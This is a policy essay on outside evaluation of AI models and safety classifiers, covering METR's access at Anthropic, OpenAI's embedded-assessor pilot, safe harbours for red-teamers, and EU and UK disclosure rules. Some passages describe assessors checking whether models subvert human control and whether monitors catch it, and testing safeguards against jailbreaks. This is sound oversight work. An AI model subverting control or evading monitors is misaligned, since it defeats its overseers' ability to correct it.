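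Developers usually want time to respond before publication. In September, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors would give companies time to fix what assessors find. A delay makes sense if a report describes a way past a filter. But if a classifier misses 40 of an evaluator's 200 harmful items and the developer trains it on those 40, it might then catch all 200 while still missing nearly 20% of new items. An evaluator can guard against this by showing the developer only half of the items and retesting on the other half. The report should give both the original result and the retest, because customers relied on the original version.

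### METR at Anthropic

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic began with METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff were working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic could require some redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. Evaluators are supposed to see this material and publish their conclusions.

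METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR disagreed with Anthropic in public even though it depended on the company's goodwill for access.

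In the companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details were confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had been made, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

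Redaction need not be so heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions. Classifier test results should also be easier to publish than evidence about how a company does research, because the main results are a few error rates, from which a competitor could learn little about how to build the classifier. A contract could specify in advance that the developer cannot redact those rates.

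Critics also question whether METR is independent enough. METR doesn't accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though AI companies give it free access and free use of their models. It is funded by donations and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) nevertheless concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR.

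The hardest objection to answer is that Anthropic can end METR's access. A bank has no such power over its government supervisor. METR's disagreement with Anthropic is some evidence that social ties don't prevent criticism, but it can't show how METR would behave if a harsh finding might end the arrangement.

### OpenAI's pilot and its critics

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Transluce, Apollo Research (which studies whether AI models deceive their developers) and Goodfire (a company that analyses models' internal workings). According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs in internal use,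 and whether OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind it.

The assessors' access is narrower than the September promise suggested. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal chat. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee could hardly use this route to report a problem quietly.

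OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors, but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet the commitment OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made on 12 September. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's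 own researchers.

By 4 December Apollo had said that OpenAI limited its access, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive result would still be useful if Apollo explained the reason for it, but a developer would probably prefer that result to a clear failure. Evaluators could reduce the temptation to limit access by agreeing in advance which missing evidence will count against the developer.

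### The UK AI Security Institute

Government testers also depend on permission to test models. Britain's AI Security Institute usually tests new models before their release. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited a *Politico* report that the White House had asked both companies not to share their latest models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. The models included Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6. An American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

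The restriction seems to have been brief. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cited a report in the *Telegraph* on 11 October that the administration had reversed its request. But the episode shows that the institute could lose early access because of another government's decision, even if the developer is willing to provide it.

### What these arrangements cover about classifiers

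Nearly all of this work concerns whole models, and none of the announced terms requires anyone to publish a classifier's miss rate. The closest commitment is in the "safeguard stack", one of the four areas in OpenAI's September principles. Assessors with grey-box access, which lies between queries alone and full access to the weights, would test whether OpenAI's safeguards, including classifiers, survive jailbreaks and stop its models from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The pilot that followed in November includes plans for METR to test OpenAI's monitors. These have misses and false alarms like any classifier, but they detect misbehaviour by AI models rather than harmful posts or pictures.

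Government institutes have already tested some safeguards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that work by the British and American institutes, including on safeguards against biological misuse, led to concrete improvements. This is evidence that outside testing can improve a product, but it doesn't show customers how often a filter fails.

Other tests deliberately leave the classifiers out. OpenAI reports that the British institute ran one set of cyberattack tests this way, to measure what the model could do without them. The result is therefore not a test of the finished product. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators disclose exactly which system they tested, which should include whether the classifiers were on.

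With the right access, an evaluator could use both kinds of test to isolate the classifier's contribution. OpenAI has let some outside testers try models with and without safeguards. Here are invented results for the same 100 dangerous requests under three conditions:

| Safeguards switched on | Requests that got a dangerous answer |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| The model's own refusals | 24 |
| Refusals and the classifier | 4 |

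The first and last rows show that the safeguards together stop 95% of the dangerous answers. Without the middle row, readers couldn't tell that the classifier stops 20 of the 24 that get past the model's refusals, or 83%.

None of the published terms mention classifiers for social network moderation or child abuse images. A contract for those would be simpler in some ways, because the evaluator could measure an error rate without reading internal chat or interviewing researchers. Irene Solaiman, now head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. A test of a classifier on a fixed set of labelled items is easy to repeat.

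### Testing without an invitation

A developer may never invite outside researchers to test its classifier. The researchers who tested Twitch's chat filter broke the site's terms of service and repeatedly lost their accounts. Researchers who test without an invitation risk a lawsuit as well as a ban, which may deter many from starting.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds of protection in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its system in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to close their accounts. Companies worry that attackers would pose as researchers, so under the proposal an independent body, such as a university, could vet applicants, and the company would no longer choose who evaluates its system.

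The technical part is especially important for tests of classifiers. To measure a miss rate, a tester has to submit many harmful items, which is the behaviour that gets accounts closed. If the company closes the account after 50 of 1,000 items, the margin of error on the miss rate is about 4.5 times as wide as it would be with all 1,000.

The promises that companies have published are mostly narrower. OpenAI states in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it permits good-faith red teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses) through its programme that rewards people for reporting flaws. The programme's 2024 rules on Bugcrowd, a site that hosts such programmes, required researchers to keep a flaw confidential until OpenAI authorised publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. OpenAI's policy on numbering security flaws excludes jailbreaks and other ways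 around its content rules, and directs people who find them to other channels. These arrangements are better suited to reporting a single flaw than to reporting that a working classifier misses, say, 30% of hateful posts, since that error rate can't be fixed with a patch in 90 days.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further for some researchers. Companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, agree not to retaliate legally or technically against the independent evaluators they give access to, as long as the evaluators avoid certain kinds of harm and follow the company's disclosure procedure. Meta declined to sign the code. The promise covers only powerful general-purpose models and evaluators the company has accepted, so it wouldn't have protected the Twitch researchers.

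No company can offer protection from criminal law. A vendor could promise not to sue someone who tests its classifier on abuse images, but the tester would still be committing a crime by possessing them.

### What the law can require

A legal duty has one great advantage over a contract, which is that the developer can't withdraw it after a bad result. European and British rules differ in what they produce:

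| Rule | Whom it covers | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, transparency reports | Online services except small ones | A public error rate, calculated by the company |
| DSA, Article 40 | The largest platforms and search engines | Data from which researchers can calculate a public error rate |
| EU temporary rules on detecting child abuse, 2021 to April 2026 | Messaging and email services that chose to scan | Public figures on false positives, but no miss rate |
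| UK accreditation of detection technology | Products for finding child abuse and terrorist material | Private evidence and a public approval |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Paperwork, and private findings if the European Commission investigates |

### The Digital Services Act

Article 40 comes closest to a legal right to test. It covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator, usually the one in the country where the platform has its European headquarters. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and promise to publish their results free of charge. The research must concern risks to society in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content, or how well platforms reduce those risks.

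If the regulator accepts the application, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to object that it doesn't hold the data, or that sharing them would endanger its security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to meet the request, and the regulator decides. More detailed rules, which took effect on 29 October 2025, mention data about content-moderation systems as something researchers may request.

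A researcher could therefore ask for 20,000 randomly chosen posts with the score the platform's classifier gave each one. At a prevalence of 0.7%, about 140 would be hateful. If the classifier caught 80% of them, the margin of error on that rate would be about 7 percentage points. The platform would have to draw the sample from everything people uploaded, including posts it later removed. If the sample included only posts that were still visible, most of the hateful posts the classifier caught would be missing, and it would seem to catch almost nothing.

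The researcher gets data rather than the classifier itself, so they can't test it on new slang or altered spellings. The right doesn't cover a company that only sells classifiers to platforms, though a researcher could study such a classifier through the results of a large platform that uses it. Private messages would also raise harder privacy questions than public posts.

Another part of the DSA requires companies to publish error rates without being asked. Their transparency reports must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break these down by EU language. This is the nearest thing to a general duty to publish a classifier's accuracy, but the law largely lets companies choose how to calculate it. A company can simply count the automatic removals it reversed after complaints. Suppose a platform removes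 10,000 posts automatically, users appeal 500 of the removals and the platform reverses 300. It can report an error rate of 3%, although it hasn't checked the 9,500 removals that nobody appealed. The figure also leaves out every harmful post that the classifier missed.

### The temporary rules on child abuse material

EU privacy law normally forbids companies from scanning private messages without consent. From 2021, a temporary exception let messaging and email services scan for child abuse material. In return, they had to publish yearly reports that included the number and rate of false positives for each technology and what they had done to reduce errors. They didn't have to estimate how much abuse material they missed.

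The Commission had to judge from these reports whether the scanning was proportionate, meaning whether its benefits justified the intrusion. In December 2023 it concluded that the available data were insufficient for a definitive answer. Companies had not reported their errors in comparable ways, and the same mistakes can produce very different error rates depending on which total a company divides by. If a service scans 10 million images and flags 1,000, 50 of them wrongly, its error rate is 5% of the flagged images but 0.0005% of all the images scanned.

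Lawmakers extended the exception in 2024 and required a standard form for the reports. The exception and the reporting duty both lapsed on 3 April 2026 because the European Parliament and the member states had not agreed on another extension. Writing the day before, François and colleagues blamed the halt to European child-safety programmes on the lack of technical information about the tools. That can be only part of the explanation, since many opponents objected to the scanning of private messages however accurate it was. But better figures would have let both sides argue about the actual number of false accusations and of children found.

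### Accredited technology in Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act lets Ofcom order a platform to use accredited technology to find child abuse or terrorist material. To be accredited, a product must meet "minimum standards of accuracy", which the government approves and publishes after taking Ofcom's advice. Ofcom has advised relying on audits instead of compulsory independent tests, although the phrase suggests a required recall or false-positive rate.

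An auditor can refuse approval if a vendor's evidence is poor, but the error rates would still come from the vendor. Platforms and the public would learn that a product had passed, but not necessarily by how much. A product that catches 70% of abuse images and one that catches 95% could hold the same accreditation, even though the first misses six times as many.

This matters more than it would in a voluntary market, where a platform that dislikes a product's documentation can normally refuse to buy it. A platform under an order from Ofcom must use something on the accredited list. The government could fix much of the problem by making publication of the audited error rates a condition of accreditation.

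### The AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Unlike METR or Transluce, it doesn't need the developer's agreement to evaluate a model. It can do the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

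Most safety classifiers fall outside these powers. The Commission's 2025 guidelines describe general-purpose models as taking large amounts of computing power to train and being able to generate text, speech, images or video, and a classifier that only returns scores generates none of these. An investigation could still cover the classifiers around a powerful chatbot indirectly, because developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the serious risks those models pose. A developer that relies on a filter to block questions about biological weapons may have to show that the filter works.

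The Commission could then test the filter with dangerous questions that few outside researchers could safely use, and measure how often it misses them. But the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and it doesn't oblige them to publish the result. Without an investigation, the developer supplies documents about its own tests.
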